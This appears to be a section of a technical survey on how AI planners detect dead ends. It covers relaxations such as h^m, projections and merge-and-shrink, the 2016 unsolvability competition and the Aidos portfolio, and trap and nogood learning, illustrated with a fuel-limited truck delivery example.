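A different test does detect this deadlock. The program works out which goals each stone can reach, then tries to assign every stone its own goal, which is impossible here. JSoko's website calls this a bipartite deadlock, after the matching algorithm that finds it. Rolling Stone already does a similar calculation for its distance estimates. Each such test covers another kind of deadlock, but according to JSoko's website, most deadlocks still go undetected.

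## How do planners detect dead ends by simplifying the problem?

Deadlock tables rely on the rules of Sokoban, but planners can use relaxations to detect dead ends in any problem written in a language like STRIPS. A relaxation is a simplified problem that keeps every plan that works in the original, though it may add plans that don't. If the relaxed problem has no plan from a given state, the original has none either, so the state is a dead end.

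Any relaxation therefore gives a sound detector. It misses a dead end whenever the relaxed problem still has a plan, and ruling out more of these false plans takes more computing time. The detector is sound only with respect to the action model. If a model of the truck problem leaves out a filling station, its relaxations do too, so the detector may flag states from which a real truck could finish the job.

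### Ignoring what actions delete

The delete relaxation is the simplified problem behind Hoffmann's heuristic, in which actions delete nothing. Every real plan still works, because the relaxed state always contains all the facts of the real one, and preconditions only require facts to be true. To test a state, a planner does the following:

1. Start with the set of facts that are true in the state.
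2. Find every action whose precondition lies within the set, and put the facts on its add list into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.
4. If a goal fact is still missing, return "dead end". Otherwise return "don't know".

The test takes polynomial time, and the final set shows why the goal cannot be reached. Muise (2018) points out in *Characterizing and Computing All Delete-Relaxed Dead-ends* that every action that could add a missing fact first needs some other missing fact.

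In the truck problem with 2 units of fuel, the first round adds "truck at B", "truck at C" and "fuel 1". The second adds "fuel 0" and puts both packages in the truck, and the third puts each package in every town. The set then contains all 14 facts, including both goal facts, so the test returns "don't know". The false plan uses only two drives, one from A to B and one from A to C. Both drives start from A with 2 units of fuel, because "truck at A" and "fuel 2" never stop being true.

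According to Hoffmann, Kissmann and Torralba (2014), in *"Distance"? Who Cares?*, many well-known heuristics recognise no more dead ends than this simple test. This is true of heuristics that measure the length of a relaxed plan and of those based on landmarks, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point. They may estimate distances much better, but researchers had treated their ability to detect dead ends as a by-product.

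### Checking facts in pairs and triples

Patrik Haslum and Héctor Geffner introduced a stricter family of relaxations in 2000, the critical-path heuristics *h<sup>m</sup>*. They keep track of which sets of up to *m* facts can be true at the same time. For a state *s* and a set of facts *G*, the value *h<sup>m</sup>*(*s*, *G*) estimates how many steps it takes to make all of *G* true:

- If *s* already contains *G*, the value is 0.
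- If *G* has at most *m* facts, consider each action *a* that adds some of *G* and deletes none of it. Before *a*, the facts in (*G* \ add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*) must all be true. The value is 1 plus the smallest estimate for any of these earlier sets, or infinity if there is no such action.
- If *G* has more than *m* facts, the value is the largest estimate for any subset of *m* facts.

The heuristic assigns infinity to sets of facts that are reachable only from one another. It is a relaxation because it treats a larger set as reachable whenever all its subsets of at most *m* facts are. With *m* = 1, it detects the same dead ends as the delete relaxation.

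With *m* = 2, it rejects the truck problem with 2 units of fuel. The truck can't have package 1 on board and 2 units of fuel, because it has to drive to B to collect the package. It also can't be at A with 1 unit, because it leaves A with 2 and returns with none. To bring package 1 to C, the truck would have to leave A with the package on board and 1 or 2 units of fuel. Both cases contain an unreachable pair, so package 1 can't get to C.

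But if the truck has 3 units of fuel, still two short of what it needs, *h*<sup>2</sup> misses the dead end. The truck can't be at B with package 2 on board and 2 units of fuel left, but any two of these three facts can occur together. The truck can be at B with 2 units after its first drive, it can pick up package 2 at C with 2 units left, and it can bring package 2 to B with an empty tank. Because *h*<sup>2</sup> checks only pairs, it lets the truck unload package 2 at B with 2 units left and then use them to deliver package 1. *h*<sup>3</sup> checks the three facts together and correctly rejects the problem.

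The time and memory required grow rapidly with *m*. A problem with 1,000 facts has about 500,000 pairs, 166 million triples and 41 billion sets of four. *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency* (Bäckström, Jonsson and Ståhlberg, 2013) reports timings for an admittedly inefficient implementation on a small logic puzzle. *h*<sup>2</sup> proved it unsolvable in 0.2 seconds, *h*<sup>3</sup> took 12.6 seconds, *h*<sup>4</sup> took 14 minutes, and *h*<sup>5</sup> ran out of memory.

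Computing *h*<sup>3</sup> takes longer than computing *h*<sup>2</sup>, but it can detect many more dead ends. In *Tailoring Pattern Databases for Unsolvable Planning Instances*, Ståhlberg (2017) ran both on the starting states of 183 unsolvable problems. *h*<sup>2</sup> proved 23 of them unsolvable, taking at most 4 seconds each, and *h*<sup>3</sup> proved 58, usually within 5 minutes each. Running *h*<sup>3</sup> is practical once per problem, but not for each of the millions of states in a search.

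A planner can also keep track of a few larger sets instead of all sets of a given size. *Adapting h++ for Proving Plan Non-Existence* (Haslum, 2016) describes a planner that finds a plan for the delete relaxation, checks whether it solves the original problem, and strengthens the relaxation if it doesn't. On an unsolvable problem, this process is guaranteed to reach a relaxation with no plan, but the relaxation may grow exponentially before then. Other planners add sets during the search, using the dead ends they run into.

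### Dropping variables

Many planners first group facts into variables that each have exactly one value at a time. The four variables in the truck problem are the truck's position, its fuel level, and the positions of the two packages. A projection keeps some variables and removes the others from the preconditions, effects and goal. Every plan for the original problem still works in the projection, because removing conditions can't make an action inapplicable.

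Ignoring package 2 reduces the 144 possible states to 36, of which only 7 are reachable from the start. Delivering package 1 alone takes three drives: to B, back to A and on to C. With 2 units of fuel, this simplified problem, or projection, has no plan, so the full problem has none either.

Planners often store the results for a projection in a pattern database, a table that lists each projected state's distance to the goal. Looking up a state then takes very little time. To detect dead ends, a planner needs to store only the projected states from which the goal is unreachable.

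The table has to be rebuilt if the goal changes. The delete relaxation and *h<sup>m</sup>* instead work forwards from a single state, and one computation shows which facts are unreachable from it, whatever the goal. They may therefore suit an agent whose tasks keep changing, though it has to repeat the computation in every new state.

Choosing which variables to keep is hard, so Bäckström and colleagues work through the possible sets in order of size. Their test checks single variables, then pairs, and so on up to a size limit *k*, stopping as soon as it finds a projection without a plan. It skips sets that split into unconnected parts and sets with no goal variable, whose projections are trivially solvable. With *n* variables of at most *d* values each, checking all sets of size *k* takes time roughly proportional to (*n* choose *k*) × *d*<sup>2*k*</sup> × the number of actions.

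They tried the test on six unsolvable problems, a sample they acknowledge was small and probably biased. It proved all six unsolvable, taking between 15 milliseconds and 5 minutes, and never needed more than seven variables at once. The standard planners FF, Fast Downward and LAMA proved at most one of the six unsolvable within half an hour. On that one, the planners that succeeded took 17 to 26 minutes, while search without a heuristic took 10 seconds.

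Bäckström and colleagues also describe a problem that is hard for their test. It has a ring of *n* switches, all off, and each can be turned on only if the one before it is on. The goal is to turn on one of them, which is impossible because no action applies at the start. But if a projection drops any switch, the next one loses its precondition, and turning it on starts a chain that leads to the goal. The test must therefore include all *n* switches to detect the dead end. The delete relaxation detects it in one round because it also has no applicable action at the start.

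Choosing better projections improves detection only to a limited extent. Ståhlberg had a cluster generate 20 million random pattern databases per problem, picked the 1,500 with the most dead ends, and tested them on dead ends near the start. In six of eight domains, they recognised on average between 76% and 91% of these dead ends, but they recognised only 28% in a domain of logic puzzles and none in sliding-tile puzzles. Collections that his own method built in 20 minutes did about as well in most domains, so he concluded that further progress would have to come from combining projections with other techniques.

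Planners can use *h*<sup>2</sup> or *h*<sup>3</sup> to find combinations of facts that can never occur, and remove those combinations from the projections. In one trading problem, this raised the average share of dead ends in a projection from 3.6% to 88.4%.

### Merge-and-shrink

Merge-and-shrink uses every variable but ignores some differences between states. It starts with a small graph for each variable, showing how actions change its value. It then combines the graphs two at a time until one graph covers every variable. Whenever a graph gets too large, the method shrinks it by treating several states as one. The merged state keeps all the outgoing actions of its members, so shrinking never removes a real plan, but it can add plans that don't work in the original problem.

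Earlier versions tried to preserve the distance to the goal. Hoffmann and colleagues realised that a dead-end detector can merge many more states because it only has to preserve whether the goal is reachable. Their method relies on actions that involve only the variables already in the graph. The planner can always take these actions, whatever the values of the other variables. It can therefore merge states in two cases without losing any information about solvability:

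- If such actions lead from one state to another and back again, the two states are either both solvable or both dead ends.
- Once the graph includes all the goal variables, the planner can merge a goal state with any state from which such actions lead to it.

Suppose the graph so far covers the truck's position and package 1, which gives 12 states. When the truck is at B, it can load and unload the package there however much fuel it has, so "package 1 at B" and "package 1 in truck" can count as the same state. The same applies at A and C, leaving 9 states. A method that preserves distances has to keep each pair separate because loading takes a step.

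If the planner uses only lossless merges, the final graph is a perfect dead-end detector, and the planner doesn't need to search. But the graph can be exponentially large, so in practice the planner may have to limit its size and accept some false plans.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared methods on 183 unsolvable problems from eight domains, with limits of 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory. One domain, NoMystery, has 25 delivery problems in which the trucks have 50% to 90% of the fuel they need.

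| Method | Proved unsolvable, of 183 | NoMystery, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| *h*<sup>2</sup> on the starting state only | 23 | 0 |
| Bäckström and colleagues' projections | 39 | 8 |
| Search without a detector | 66 | 0 |
| Search with the delete relaxation | 78 | 0 |
| Symbolic search, which handles large sets of states at once, with *h*<sup>2</sup> | 98 | 14 |
| Merge-and-shrink, preserving distance | 101 | 25 |
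| Merge-and-shrink, preserving only solvability | 111 | 25 |
| The same, with *h*<sup>2</sup> to simplify the problem first | 119 | 25 |

Merge-and-shrink clearly did best, but only a small part of its lead came from discarding distances. Doing so let it solve ten more problems, all sliding-tile puzzles that a search without any detector also solved. Changing the order in which it merges variables added 14. Discarding distances helped more on another set of delivery problems, with two trucks and slightly too little fuel, where it raised the success rate from 84% to 100%.

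These problems were all unsolvable from the start. Hoffmann and colleagues reported only limited success in detecting dead ends within solvable problems, which is harder and matters most to an agent.

### Why fuel is difficult

A truck can have enough fuel for each part of its job but not for the whole job. A planner detects the shortage only by adding up the fuel for the whole job, a step that fast relaxations skip to save time. The delete relaxation never subtracts fuel. *h*<sup>2</sup> subtracts it, but can combine the fuel level from one trip with the cargo from another. A projection onto one package makes the whole tank available for delivering that package.

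The truck problem needs 5 units, so each column below shows a dead end.

| Detector | 2 units | 3 units | 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete relaxation | missed | missed | missed |
| *h*<sup>2</sup> | found | missed | missed |
| Projection without package 2 | found | missed | missed |
| *h*<sup>3</sup> | found | found | found |

With 3 or 4 units of fuel, no projection reveals the dead end. Dropping either package leaves a task that takes three drives, which the truck has enough fuel to make. Dropping the fuel level lets the truck drive without using fuel, and dropping the truck's position lets it load and unload anywhere.

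A large shortage is much easier to detect than a small one. In NoMystery, Ståhlberg found that fewer than five variables were enough on average to prove a problem unsolvable, and an optimised version of Bäckström and colleagues' test proved all 25 problems unsolvable. The easiest case is when there isn't enough fuel for even one move. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) reports that the planner OPTIC rejected 101 problems before searching, because no robot had enough battery charge to move.

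Ideally, an agent would detect the shortage when the truck is only one or two units short, since an earlier choice may still have been avoidable. Relaxations that take little compute are least likely to reveal it then.

### The 2016 competition

Before 2016, almost all problems in the international planning competitions had a solution, so developers had little reason to make planners good at detecting dead ends. In 2016, Christian Muise and Nir Lipovetzky organised a separate contest for unsolvable problems. Its rules are on the website *Unsolvability International Planning Competition*.

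Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem, and had to answer "solvable", "unsolvable" or "unknown". Only correct answers of "unsolvable" earned points. The organisers included solvable problems, some difficult, to catch planners that answered "unsolvable" whenever they failed to find a plan. A single false claim disqualified a planner from the whole domain, while "unknown" carried no penalty. The scoring therefore favoured sound detectors that miss as few unsolvable problems as possible.

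The winner was Aidos, a portfolio, meaning a planner that runs several methods one after another. Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues (2016), in *Fast Downward Aidos*, describe how they built it. They used automatic tuning to produce 23 configurations and tested them on 928 problems. Three configurations together solved everything that any of the 23 could solve, and they became the main components:

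- **Dead-end pattern databases.** Aidos goes through projections of increasing size and stores every partial state from which the projection has no plan. A breadth-first search then discards all states that match one of them.
- **Dead-end potentials.** Aidos looks for a way of scoring states such that no action ever lowers the score, but the current state scores higher than any goal state. If such a score exists, the goal is unreachable. In the Spanner domain, the number of loose nuts minus the number of unused spanners is one example. Tightening a nut lowers both numbers by one, so the score stays the same. With three nuts and two spanners it starts at 1, but it can't be above 0 once every nut is tight. Aidos builds its scores from weights on single facts and pairs of facts, and finds the weights by linear programming.
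- **Resource detection.** Aidos looks for a variable that can change only a limited number of times, such as a fuel level that never rises. It drops this variable, converts it into a budget, and searches for a plan within that budget. For the truck with 4 units, it would look for a plan with at most four drives and find none. It considers only variables with at least five values, so it would ignore a smaller tank.

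The main version of Aidos first used *h*<sup>2</sup> to remove actions that could never be part of a plan. It then ran potentials for 1 second and pattern databases for 4 seconds, because these methods often settle a problem almost immediately. After that, it spent up to 7 minutes on resource detection, 21 minutes on pattern databases and the remaining 100 seconds on potentials.

After the contest, Seipp and colleagues ran the components separately on its 455 problems. The whole portfolio solved 263. Potentials alone solved 234, and pattern databases solved up to 195. Plain breadth-first search solved 174, so many of the problems were small enough to solve without any detector. Without the *h*<sup>2</sup> step, the portfolio solved 20 fewer problems.

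Resource detection was disappointing, even though it seems well suited to problems with limited fuel. It solved 9 of the 29 delivery problems of this kind, while pattern databases solved 14. Its main weakness is that it can handle only one resource at a time. In problems with two rovers, it treated only one rover's energy as a budget, so the other rover could do all the work without drawing on that budget.

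All three versions of Aidos proved more problems unsolvable than any other entrant, according to the software release *Fast Downward Aidos* (2020). Ståhlberg later ran the main contenders on Hoffmann and colleagues' 183 problems. Aidos solved 170, the runner-up SymPA 148, and Ståhlberg's own pattern databases up to 147. He noted that comparing a single method with a portfolio like Aidos is hardly fair. The result is still encouraging for planning, because a planner can combine sound detectors without risking a false alarm.

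### Since the competition

The competition's problems have become a standard test set, and Aidos was still the leading planner in 2022. That year, *Detecting Unsolvability Based on Separating Functions* (Christen, Eriksson and colleagues, 2022) identified dead ends that Aidos misses in puzzles where the goal is unreachable because of whether a number is odd or even.

The best-known example is the 14-15 puzzle, in which 15 numbered tiles slide around a four-by-four box. All the tiles start in order except the last two, which are swapped. No sequence of moves can put them all in order. Along a winding path through the box, every move changes the number of pairs of tiles in the wrong order by an even amount. That number starts at 1, so it can never become 0.

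Christen and colleagues wrote a program that finds such arguments automatically. It looks for a set of facts, or of pairs of facts, where no action changes whether the number of true ones is odd or even, but that number is odd at the start and even at the goal, or the reverse. It does this by solving a system of linear equations, which takes polynomial time. Using pairs, the program proved that all 20 unsolvable sliding-tile problems in the test set had no solution, while Aidos proved this for 10. Using single facts, it did the same for all 74 problems based on the puzzle Lights Out, compared with 36 for Aidos.

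On most other domains, Aidos did much better. It proved that 14 of 24 delivery problems with too little fuel were unsolvable, while the parity program proved none. Christen and colleagues suggest adding their method to portfolios, where it could run before a search that handles the remaining problems. Ståhlberg and colleagues instead trained detectors on small examples from a single domain and compared them with existing heuristics.

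## How do planners find inescapable regions and learn from failed searches?

A planner has to recompute the delete relaxation or *h<sup>m</sup>* in every new state, but a single reason often explains many dead ends. *SixthSense* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2010) gives the example of a Mars rover that has flipped upside down and can't reach its goal, wherever it is and whichever way its wheels point. "Upside down" is a nogood, a partial state description that matches only dead ends.

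A planner can check a new state against a list of nogoods very quickly. It can compile the list before the search by analysing the actions, or during the search by analysing the dead ends it reaches.

### Computing traps before the search

The ten reachable states of the truck problem with 2 units of fuel form a trap, but larger traps have far too many states to list. Lipovetzky and colleagues describe a trap by small sets of facts instead. A state belongs to the trap if it contains at least one of these sets. Their algorithm, Trapper, looks for sets of at most *k* facts:

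1. List every set of at most *k* facts that can be true together but cannot be true in a goal state.
2. Take a set *B* from the list and an action *a* that might be applicable while *B* is true. After the action, all the facts in ((*B* ∪ pre(*a*)) \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*) are certain to be true. Find the listed sets that these facts contain.
3. If there are none, or if all of them are already marked, the action may lead out of the region. Mark *B*.
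4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to mark. The unmarked sets describe a trap.

If a state contains an unmarked set and the agent takes any action, the facts that are certain afterwards must also contain an unmarked set, because otherwise Trapper would have marked the first one. The new state is therefore still in the trap. None of the listed sets can be true in a goal state, so every state in the trap is a dead end.

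Lipovetzky and colleagues illustrate this with two counters, X and Y, which start at 1 and must both reach 3. Each action raises one counter by 1, but raising either counter to 3 resets the other to 1. With *k* = 1, the list contains X = 1, X = 2, Y = 1 and Y = 2. The table shows the checks for the two X sets, and those for Y work the same way.

| Set | Action | Certain afterwards | Listed sets this contains |
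|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | Raise X to 2 | X = 2 | X = 2 |
| X = 2 | Raise X to 3 | X = 3, Y = 1 | Y = 1 |
| X = 1 or X = 2 | Raise Y to 2 | X unchanged, Y = 2 | Both |
| X = 1 or X = 2 | Raise Y to 3 | X = 1, Y = 3 | X = 1 |

Trapper marks none of the four sets, so they all remain. Together they represent the condition that at least one counter is below 3, which is true at the start and stays true whatever happens. The delete relaxation, or *h*<sup>1</sup>, misses this dead end because it ignores the resets, and it estimates that the goal is two steps away.

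In the truck problem, *k* has to be larger. If Trapper uses only the constraint that the truck, the tank and each package have one value at a time, it marks every set of one or two facts. A set of two facts can't combine the truck's position, its fuel and its cargo. With *k* = 3, the trap includes the set "truck at A, fuel 2, package 1 at B", so it covers the start of the 2-unit problem. More generally, if a projection onto *k* variables has no plan from a state, some trap made of sets of *k* facts contains that state. With *k* = 4, Trapper would find every dead end in the truck problem, but only by in effect listing the states, because four facts describe a state completely.

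### What traps save

Lipovetzky and colleagues tested Trapper on 210 problems from eight domains known to contain dead ends. They first had a breadth-first search expand the same 10,000 states with each detector and counted how many of the generated states it discarded. These are the results for five of the domains:

| Domain | *h*<sup>1</sup> | Traps, *k* = 1 | *h*<sup>2</sup> | Traps, *k* = 2 |
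|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floortile | 7,278 | 6,295 | 7,777 | 9,549 |
| Mystery | 921 | 2,399 | 3,378 | 2,526 |
| Parcprinter | 5,874 | 8,695 | 8,154 | 9,155 |
| Peg solitaire | 461 | 0 | 1,155 | 0 |
| Sokoban | 2,681 | 2,472 | 2,776 | 2,683 |

Neither approach is always better, but traps take much less time to use during the search. With *k* = 1, computing the trap took 0.1 seconds on average, and the whole run took 6.5 seconds. With *k* = 2, the run took 290 seconds, and all but about 3 of those were spent computing the trap. Calculating *h*<sup>2</sup> in every state took 848 seconds.

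Each planner then had an hour per problem. Breadth-first search alone solved 51 of the 210 problems, and with traps it solved 70, whether *k* was 1 or 2. Larger sets don't always help. In the Airport domain, the number of solved problems fell from 18 to 15 with *k* = 2 because computing the trap often ran out of time.

The clearest gain was in Floortile, where robots paint a pattern on a floor and can't walk on wet tiles, so they can block themselves in. Breadth-first search solved 8 of the 20 problems with *k* = 2, but none alone or with *k* = 1. A much more sophisticated planner, which uses a strong distance estimate called LM-Cut, solved 2 alone and 5 with the same traps.

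Trapper has to fix the size of its sets of facts in advance. Lipovetzky and colleagues describe a Sokoban maze in which two blocks close off both ends of a passage, and the puzzle is solvable only if the player is between them. Describing all the dead ends takes sets of three facts, one for the player and one for each block. With sets of two, Trapper finds only the cases where the blocks are next to each other. Considering all sets of three would take a great deal of computation, even though only a few matter here.

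### Learning from an exhausted branch

Steinmetz and Hoffmann's 2016 method learns from failed searches which sets of facts to check. It uses *h<sup>C</sup>*, a variant of *h<sup>m</sup>* that checks only the sets in a collection *C* instead of all sets of up to *m* facts. The sets in *C* can be any size. At first, *C* contains only single facts, so *h<sup>C</sup>* detects the same dead ends as the delete relaxation. Whenever the search exhausts a branch without finding the goal, the method adds sets to *C* until *h<sup>C</sup>* detects the dead end. Any choice of *C* gives a relaxation, so the detector remains sound.

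Here is how it works on the truck problem with 2 units of fuel, using a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another:

1. The truck can drive to B or to C. The detector returns "don't know" for both resulting states, and the search tries B first.
2. At B, with 1 unit left, the truck can load package 1 or drive back to A. Driving back empties the tank, so the detector flags the result.
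3. If the truck loads the package, it can then unload it again, which leads back to the previous state, or drive to A, where the tank is again empty.
4. There is nothing else to try. The two states at B, with package 1 on the ground and with package 1 in the truck, must be dead ends, although the detector missed them.

In step 4, Steinmetz and Hoffmann's program collects all the states that the search has reached from a given state. If it has explored all of them except those the detector flagged, and none is a goal state, they are all dead ends. A program that labeled a state a dead end only after confirming that all its successors were dead ends would never label the two states in this step, because each leads to the other. Cazenave and Jouandeau's Sokoban tables miss some deadlocks for the same reason.

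The program then works backwards from the goal to find what the detector missed. Package 1 must get to C, so the truck must get to C, and it can only come from A with 1 or 2 units of fuel. It can't have 2 units, because nothing refills the tank. It also can't arrive at A with 1 unit, because it would have to leave B with 2. The delete relaxation misses this conflict because the truck has 1 unit now and can drive to A, so each fact is possible separately. The program therefore adds the set "truck at A, fuel 1" to *C*.

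This set, which is not a nogood, describes a situation that the truck needs to reach but can't reach from B. With the new set, *h<sup>C</sup>* flags both states at B. The search returns to the start and tests the other branch again, where the truck has driven to C and has 1 unit of fuel left. To deliver package 2, the truck must get to B, which again requires being at A with 1 unit of fuel. The detector now flags the state at C too, so the search doesn't need to explore the branch through C to prove that the problem has no solution. It expands three states, while the same search without learning expands five.

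The savings can be much greater on larger problems. Suppose *n* packages at B are all destined for C, the only place the truck can unload them. Without learning, the search may have to go through all 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of packages on board. A search that learns loads the packages one after another, learns the same set of facts once they are all on board, and jumps straight back to the start.

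### Turning a failed state into a nogood

Calculating *h<sup>C</sup>* takes longer the more sets *C* contains, so Steinmetz and Hoffmann's program also learns nogoods that it can check first. It obtains each nogood by removing everything irrelevant from the description of a failed state.

In one dead-end state, the truck is at B with 1 unit of fuel, package 1 is on board and package 2 is at C. The other ten of the problem's 14 facts are false. "All ten of these facts are false" is already a nogood, but it describes only this state. The program adds the ten facts to the state one at a time, recalculating *h<sup>C</sup>* after each. If the detector still returns "dead end", that fact makes no difference, so the program removes it from the list.

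Moving package 2, emptying the tank or putting package 1 at A or B doesn't make the task solvable. The four remaining facts are "truck at A", "truck at C", "fuel 2" and "package 1 at C". Every state in which all four are false is a dead end, so the task can't be completed when the truck is at B with at most 1 unit of fuel and package 1 is not at C. This nogood matches 24 of the 144 possible states. Steinmetz and Hoffmann write it as a clause, a statement that at least one of the four facts is true. Every solvable state must satisfy this clause.

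A year later, *Critical-Path Dead-End Detection versus NoGoods* (Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2017) introduced a way to obtain more general nogoods. The earlier method treats the detector as a black box and tests it again after each change, while the new one uses the steps by which the detector reached its result. For the same failed state, those steps involve four subgoals: "package 1 at C", "truck at C", "truck at A with fuel 1" and "fuel 2". The last can't be reached at all, and each of the others can be reached only through another on the list. So if none of the four is true now, none will ever be true. The resulting nogood also covers a truck at A with an empty tank, and matches 36 states instead of 24.

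In principle, a planner could list all such reasons before the search and never calculate the heuristic. Steinmetz and Hoffmann managed this for *h*<sup>1</sup> on 431 of 695 unsolvable problems, but for *h*<sup>2</sup> on only 16, because the list can grow exponentially. Learning nogoods during the search was more practical. Calculating *h*<sup>2</sup> in every state took about a thousand times as long as calculating *h*<sup>1</sup>, but the search still proved 285 of the problems unsolvable, against 203 with *h*<sup>1</sup>. Learning nogoods raised the 285 to 302 with the first method and 303 with the second. The second method's nogoods were much more general, but this hardly mattered because both searches spent so much time on states that the detector doesn't flag, where nogoods can't help.

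### When learning pays

In the 2016 experiments, Steinmetz and Hoffmann focused on problems with limited resources, where dead ends are common. Besides NoMystery, they used TPP, in which a buyer has limited money, and a version of Rovers with limited energy. They gave each problem ten budgets, from half the minimum needed to 1.4 times the minimum, so half the versions had no solution. The planner had 30 minutes to find a plan or prove that there was none.

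| Method | NoMystery, of 300 | Rovers, of 300 | TPP, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search without learning | 52 | 12 | 17 |
| Depth-first search with learning | 184 | 208 | 25 |
| Standard planner with FF's heuristic | 129 | 13 | 20 |
| Standard planner with merge-and-shrink (better of two versions) | 253 | 147 | 31 |

The first two rows differ only in what the search learned. If each lesson had applied only to the branch that produced it, both searches would have explored the same states. On problems that both solved, learning reduced the number of states explored by an average factor of 412 in NoMystery and 681 in Rovers. The largest reduction was more than 70,000-fold. In TPP, the average factor was 34, and a few problems showed no reduction.

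The advantage of learning shrinks when resources are plentiful. In NoMystery with 1.4 times the necessary fuel, the standard planner solved 25 of 30 problems, while the search with learning solved 11. In most other domains that Steinmetz and Hoffmann tried, learning often substantially reduced the number of states searched, but it took more time than it saved.

### SixthSense: guess first, then verify

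Kolobov and colleagues had already developed a different way to learn nogoods in 2010, for problems in which actions can have several outcomes. Their program, SixthSense, works alongside a planner and learns from dead ends the planner has found and from sequences of actions that reach the goal. For each step of a successful sequence, it identifies a set of facts sufficient to make the rest of the sequence possible. Any state that contains all the facts in one of these sets has some chance of reaching the goal, so a nogood must contradict at least one fact in each set.

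1. SixthSense collects at least 10 dead ends and about 100 of these sufficient sets of facts. An ordinary planner can supply the sets quickly by treating each possible outcome as a separate action.
2. It builds a candidate nogood step by step. For each sufficient set that the candidate doesn't yet contradict, it adds the opposite of one of the facts in the set, favouring conditions that occur often in the dead ends.
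3. It verifies the candidate. The 100 sets are only a sample, so the candidate may also match solvable states. SixthSense merges all the matching non-goal states into a few imaginary ones, in which every fact that the candidate leaves open is both true and false. It then applies a reachability test similar to *h*<sup>2</sup>. If the goal is unreachable from all of these merged states, the candidate is a nogood.
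4. It removes conditions one at a time, keeping each removal if the shorter candidate still passes the test.

SixthSense tries again once the planner has found a set number of new dead ends, and it halves that number after a success and doubles it after a failure. Kolobov and colleagues found that very large samples made success less likely because they mixed dead ends with different causes. They therefore limited each sample to the latest 10,000 dead ends.

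SixthSense was tested on three sets of competition problems. In Drive, a car has to reach its destination with the driver alive, but the problem is written so that the car may keep going after the driver dies. A single nogood, "the driver is not alive", covers every dead end in which actions are still possible, and SixthSense always found it after 10 examples. The other two sets are versions of Exploding Blocks World, where a block may blow up when the agent handles it. For instance, if block 4 has to end up on block 8, any state in which block 8 has exploded and block 4 is not on it is a dead end. No problem needed more than a few dozen nogoods of this type.

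On the largest problems, SixthSense cut the planner's memory use by up to 90% and its running time by at least 30%, and let it solve some problems that had previously exceeded the memory limit. SixthSense almost never took more than 10% of the running time.

The verification step also limits what SixthSense can learn. Steinmetz (2022), in *Conflict-Driven Learning in AI Planning State-Space Search*, points out that it can never learn to detect a dead end that *h*<sup>2</sup> would miss. SixthSense makes the planner faster at detecting dead ends that *h*<sup>2</sup> can already find, whereas *h<sup>C</sup>* can learn to detect any dead end if *C* grows large enough. *PRP Rebooted* (2023) describes a later planner for actions with several outcomes, which generalises dead ends much as SixthSense does but verifies them with the weaker delete relaxation. It then works backwards from each nogood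 to find the actions that could lead into it, and forbids those actions in the states where they could do so.

### Learning traps during the search

In *Search and Learn* (2017), Steinmetz and Hoffmann combined learning with traps. They also relaxed the definition of a trap so that actions may lead out of it, but only to states that another detector flags as dead ends. The trap then doesn't have to describe dead ends the planner can already detect.

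When the search exhausts a group of states, the program first describes each one with a single fact that conflicts with the goal. It then checks every action that might be applicable. If an action could lead to a state that matches none of the descriptions and isn't flagged by another dead-end detector, the program makes the description more specific by adding another fact from the original state.

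In the truck problem, the two failed states at B start out as "package 1 at B" and "package 1 in truck". The second is too general, because the truck might be at C and unload the package there. Restoring the truck's position and the fuel level solves this. The first needs only the fuel level. The result is two nogoods:

- Package 1 is at B and there is 1 unit of fuel.
- Package 1 is in the truck, the truck is at B and there is 1 unit of fuel.

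From any state that matches either nogood, loading or unloading leads to another matching state, and driving empties the tank, which the delete relaxation detects. The first nogood also matches the state after the truck drives to C, so the search can again skip that branch.

Steinmetz and Hoffmann tested this on 691 unsolvable problems. A search without any detector proved 182 of them unsolvable. Traps computed in advance with *k* = 2 raised this to 199, and traps learned during the search raised it to 445. The gain came from the 325 problems with limited resources, where the number proved unsolvable rose from 34 to 304. Learning sets for *h<sup>C</sup>* solved 288 of the same 325. On the problems from the 2016 unsolvability competition, trap learning made almost no difference overall, with 129 solved instead of 131. In peg solitaire, the learned descriptions never matched any new states,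 so the time spent on them was wasted.

Trap learning also helped Aidos, the competition's winner. Steinmetz and Hoffmann had to switch off two of its components that were incompatible with trap learning. This reduced version proved 544 problems unsolvable without trap learning and 586 with it, while the original Aidos proved 558.

Steinmetz proved that a trap can need exponentially more sets than *h<sup>C</sup>*, and vice versa. His examples use abstract variables, but one resembles a row of lamps that must all be switched on, where turning on the power they need burns out one of them. A trap needs only a few short descriptions, which together state that the power is off or some lamp has burnt out, while *h<sup>C</sup>* needs exponentially many sets. The other example resembles a group of unlit candles. Each can stand in either of two places while unlit, and can be lit only from a candle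 that is already burning. The delete relaxation shows at once that no candle will ever burn. A trap has to list every possible arrangement of the candles, because any description that omits a candle also matches states in which that candle is burning.

Steinmetz concluded that for learning to help, the search must confirm dead ends quickly, the lessons must apply to other states, and learning must save more effort than it requires. Problems with limited resources typically meet these conditions, but few other competition domains do. He wrote that the methods, as they stood, were not an empirical breakthrough.

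### Why an agent can't simply do the same

A planner that learns during its search learns by visiting dead ends. These visits use only computing time, because they happen in memory and the planner can continue from any earlier state. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) contrasts this kind of search, which dead ends do not affect, with real-time search, where the agent must always be able to reach the next state from its current one. A real truck with 5 units of fuel would already be in the dead end by the time it had learned from a wasted trip to B.

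To learn from dead ends safely, an agent needs either an action model or a copy of its environment that it can reset, such as a test version of a software system, so that its mistakes have no consequences. With a copy, the agent can confirm that a state is a dead end only by trying every available action in that state and every state that follows, so it must know all the available actions and recognize states it has already visited.

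Generalising from a confirmed dead end is even harder without an action model, because these methods test impossible states. Steinmetz and Hoffmann's program can add "truck at A" to a state in which the truck is at B, which puts the truck in two places at once. SixthSense tests states in which facts are both true and false. A program can test such states using written preconditions and effects, but a copy of the real environment cannot be put into them. An agent with only a copy could still build candidates from observed failures and successes, as in the first half of SixthSense's method. It could not verify them, so some would cause false alarms, but they might still be useful as warnings.

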